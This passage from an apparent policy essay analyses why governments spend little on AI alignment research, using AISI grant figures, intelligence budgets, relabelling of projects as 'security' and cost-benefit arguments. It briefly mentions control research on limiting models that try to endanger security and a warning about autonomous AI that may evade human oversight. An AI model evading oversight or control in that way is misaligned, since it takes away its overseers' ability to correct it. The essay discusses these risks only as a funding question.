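Grant applications are a better test of whether a shortage of researchers is limiting spending. If it were, a call for proposals would attract few good ones and the funder would have money left over. The Alignment Project instead had more good proposals than it could fund. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about 7.5% of applicants succeeded. At the NSF, which funds university research in the United States, the rate for competitive proposals is about 18%.

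A first application is easy to write, and many of the 800 applications may have been poor or off the subject. The 41 shortlisted projects that got nothing are better evidence of a funding shortfall, because AISI had already judged them on relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. At the average grant of £450,000, funding all of them would have cost about £18 million. Some of the 41 presumably failed on quality after expert review, so the real shortfall was smaller. But researchers knew how much money was on offer, and a larger fund might have drawn proposals from people who didn't apply.

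The Alignment Project also shows that the supply of researchers can grow. Its grant recipients include Yale and MIT economists who usually study incentives and information, and Stanford scientists working on ways to make AI training more predictable. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, treated $10 million over two years as enough to test whether a research area could make substantial progress, and called it a modest sum for a government.

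A shortage of researchers is therefore a poor explanation for spending in the tens of millions, though it might limit spending in the hundreds of millions. If AISI had given £450,000 to each of its 800 applicants, it would have spent £360 million, much of it on projects its reviewers had turned down. Private funders will soon test this limit, since they expect to give over three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (deathisbad, 2026), a blogger's notes from mapping the field's organisations, calls this an "incoming flood". If good researchers are scarce, the extra money will mainly raise salaries.

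A minister may also believe that the researchers exist but that their work won't succeed. In the allocation model described earlier, a government can fear one risk more than another and still spend all its money on the other, because spending reduces it more. AISI's doubts about current safety techniques might lead one minister to fund the development of better ones and another to fund something with a record of working.

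### Secret money and other names

Some of the money may be secret. The United States publishes only the total for its national intelligence programme, $76.5 billion appropriated for fiscal 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how much, if any, goes to the safety of advanced AI. A thousandth of that total would be $76.5 million, more than seven times CAISI's 2026 budget.

Secret money probably goes more to preventing misuse than misalignment, because intelligence agencies exist to deal with hostile people and states. The National Security Agency has run an AI Security Center since 2023, mainly to protect American AI from foreign adversaries. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has also warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as quoted by a peer in the House of Lords. But an agency that tracks spies and terrorists is unlikely to have a large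 alignment laboratory.

Labels are a bigger problem than secrecy because the same experiment can be labelled in different ways. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI asks researchers for ways to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security", even when the systems try to. This describes control research, the study of how to limit a model that might be misaligned. An official who read only the words "collective security" might file the grant under national security, and a reporter might then count it as counterterrorism spending.

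The British government has had reason to prefer the word "security" since it renamed AISI, and the unit for rogue agents in the October 2026 Budget is also a "security" unit. If relabelling were common, the project descriptions in security budgets should include research on misalignment. AISI fits this pattern, since its publications and grants contain about as much on misalignment as on misuse.

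Little of CAISI's work resembles misalignment research, whatever its label. Relabelling therefore probably hides a good deal of misalignment spending in Britain but less in the United States.

### How much should governments spend?

The economist Charles Jones argued for very large spending in a 2025 working paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of national income annually could be justified under a wide range of assumptions. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, or 30,000 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

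To apply the argument to Britain, suppose the government values preventing one death at £2 million and the population is 69 million. A catastrophe that killed everyone in the country would then cost £138 trillion, without counting people abroad or future generations. Spending £100 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by about one in 1.4 million (£100 million divided by £138 trillion).

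Those who want more money for safety research think it can easily reduce the risk. They also argue that companies racing one another will neglect work that benefits everyone, and that public funding is tiny beside what the industry spends on making AI more powerful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares a £4 million British scheme for protecting society from AI, and pledges from companies, with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The comparison shows how fast the technology is moving, but not how much safety research is needed, since a good test may cost the same for a cheap model as for an expensive one.

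The main objection is that nobody can tell whether £100 million of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, by one in a thousand or not at all. When the loss is large enough, almost any assumed probability justifies almost any budget. Mueller and Stewart found the same problem in American counter-terrorism, where the results depended on how likely officials thought a nuclear attack was.

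Others would spend on harms that are already happening. Hashim and Irwin reported that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Olson's column cites errors and damage to mental health. The effects of spending on such harms are easier to measure. For example, a finance ministry can check whether a fraud unit that costs £10 million a year stops £30 million of scams, and close the unit if it fails. Brookings' recorded discussion *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) covers whether fears about human survival overshadow immediate threats.

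The case for adoption rests on what people would lose without AI. Suppose £100 million of AI tools helped the health service prevent 50 deaths a year. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit would be £100 million, the same as that of a one-in-1.4-million cut in the chance of everyone dying. A cautious minister could reasonably choose the tools, because doctors can count the patients saved. But adoption budgets often lack such evidence too. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that when AI companies warn of existential risks from their own products, the public that funds the technology should demand more than promises of economic growth.

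The two sides disagree more about whether the research works than about values. Someone who cares only about people alive today could still favour a large alignment budget if she thought the danger was ten years away and money would reduce it, while someone who cares about distant generations could oppose that budget if she thought researchers had no useful idea of what to do. Some of the spending would also satisfy both sides. *Expert Survey* argues that making AI more reliable would lead to wider adoption, so even a government that wanted only growth would have a reason to fund some of this research.

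### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The grant figures are evidence against a shortage of researchers as an explanation, at least at current levels of spending. Secrecy is also unlikely to be the main cause, because including hidden budgets would probably widen the funding gap between misuse and misalignment. Relabelling explains part of the gap in Britain, where AISI's published work makes it possible to check.

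Low concern is hard to distinguish from the lack of an agency. Governments create agencies for the dangers they fear and then hear more about those dangers from the agencies' staff, so a lack of either concern or an agency leads to a lack of the other. It is also hard to tell from a budget whether a government is regulating companies or leaving the problem to them, since the companies pay in both cases. The difference is in the law, which makes the EU the easiest case to interpret and the US federal government one of the hardest.

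Budgets also don't show whether a minister thinks the danger is small or thinks it is large but doubts that research will help. A minister with either view would turn down a £20 million alignment programme and could still give a speech about keeping humans in control. Officials' advice to ministers on rejected bids might show which reason the officials gave, but finance ministries seldom publish it.
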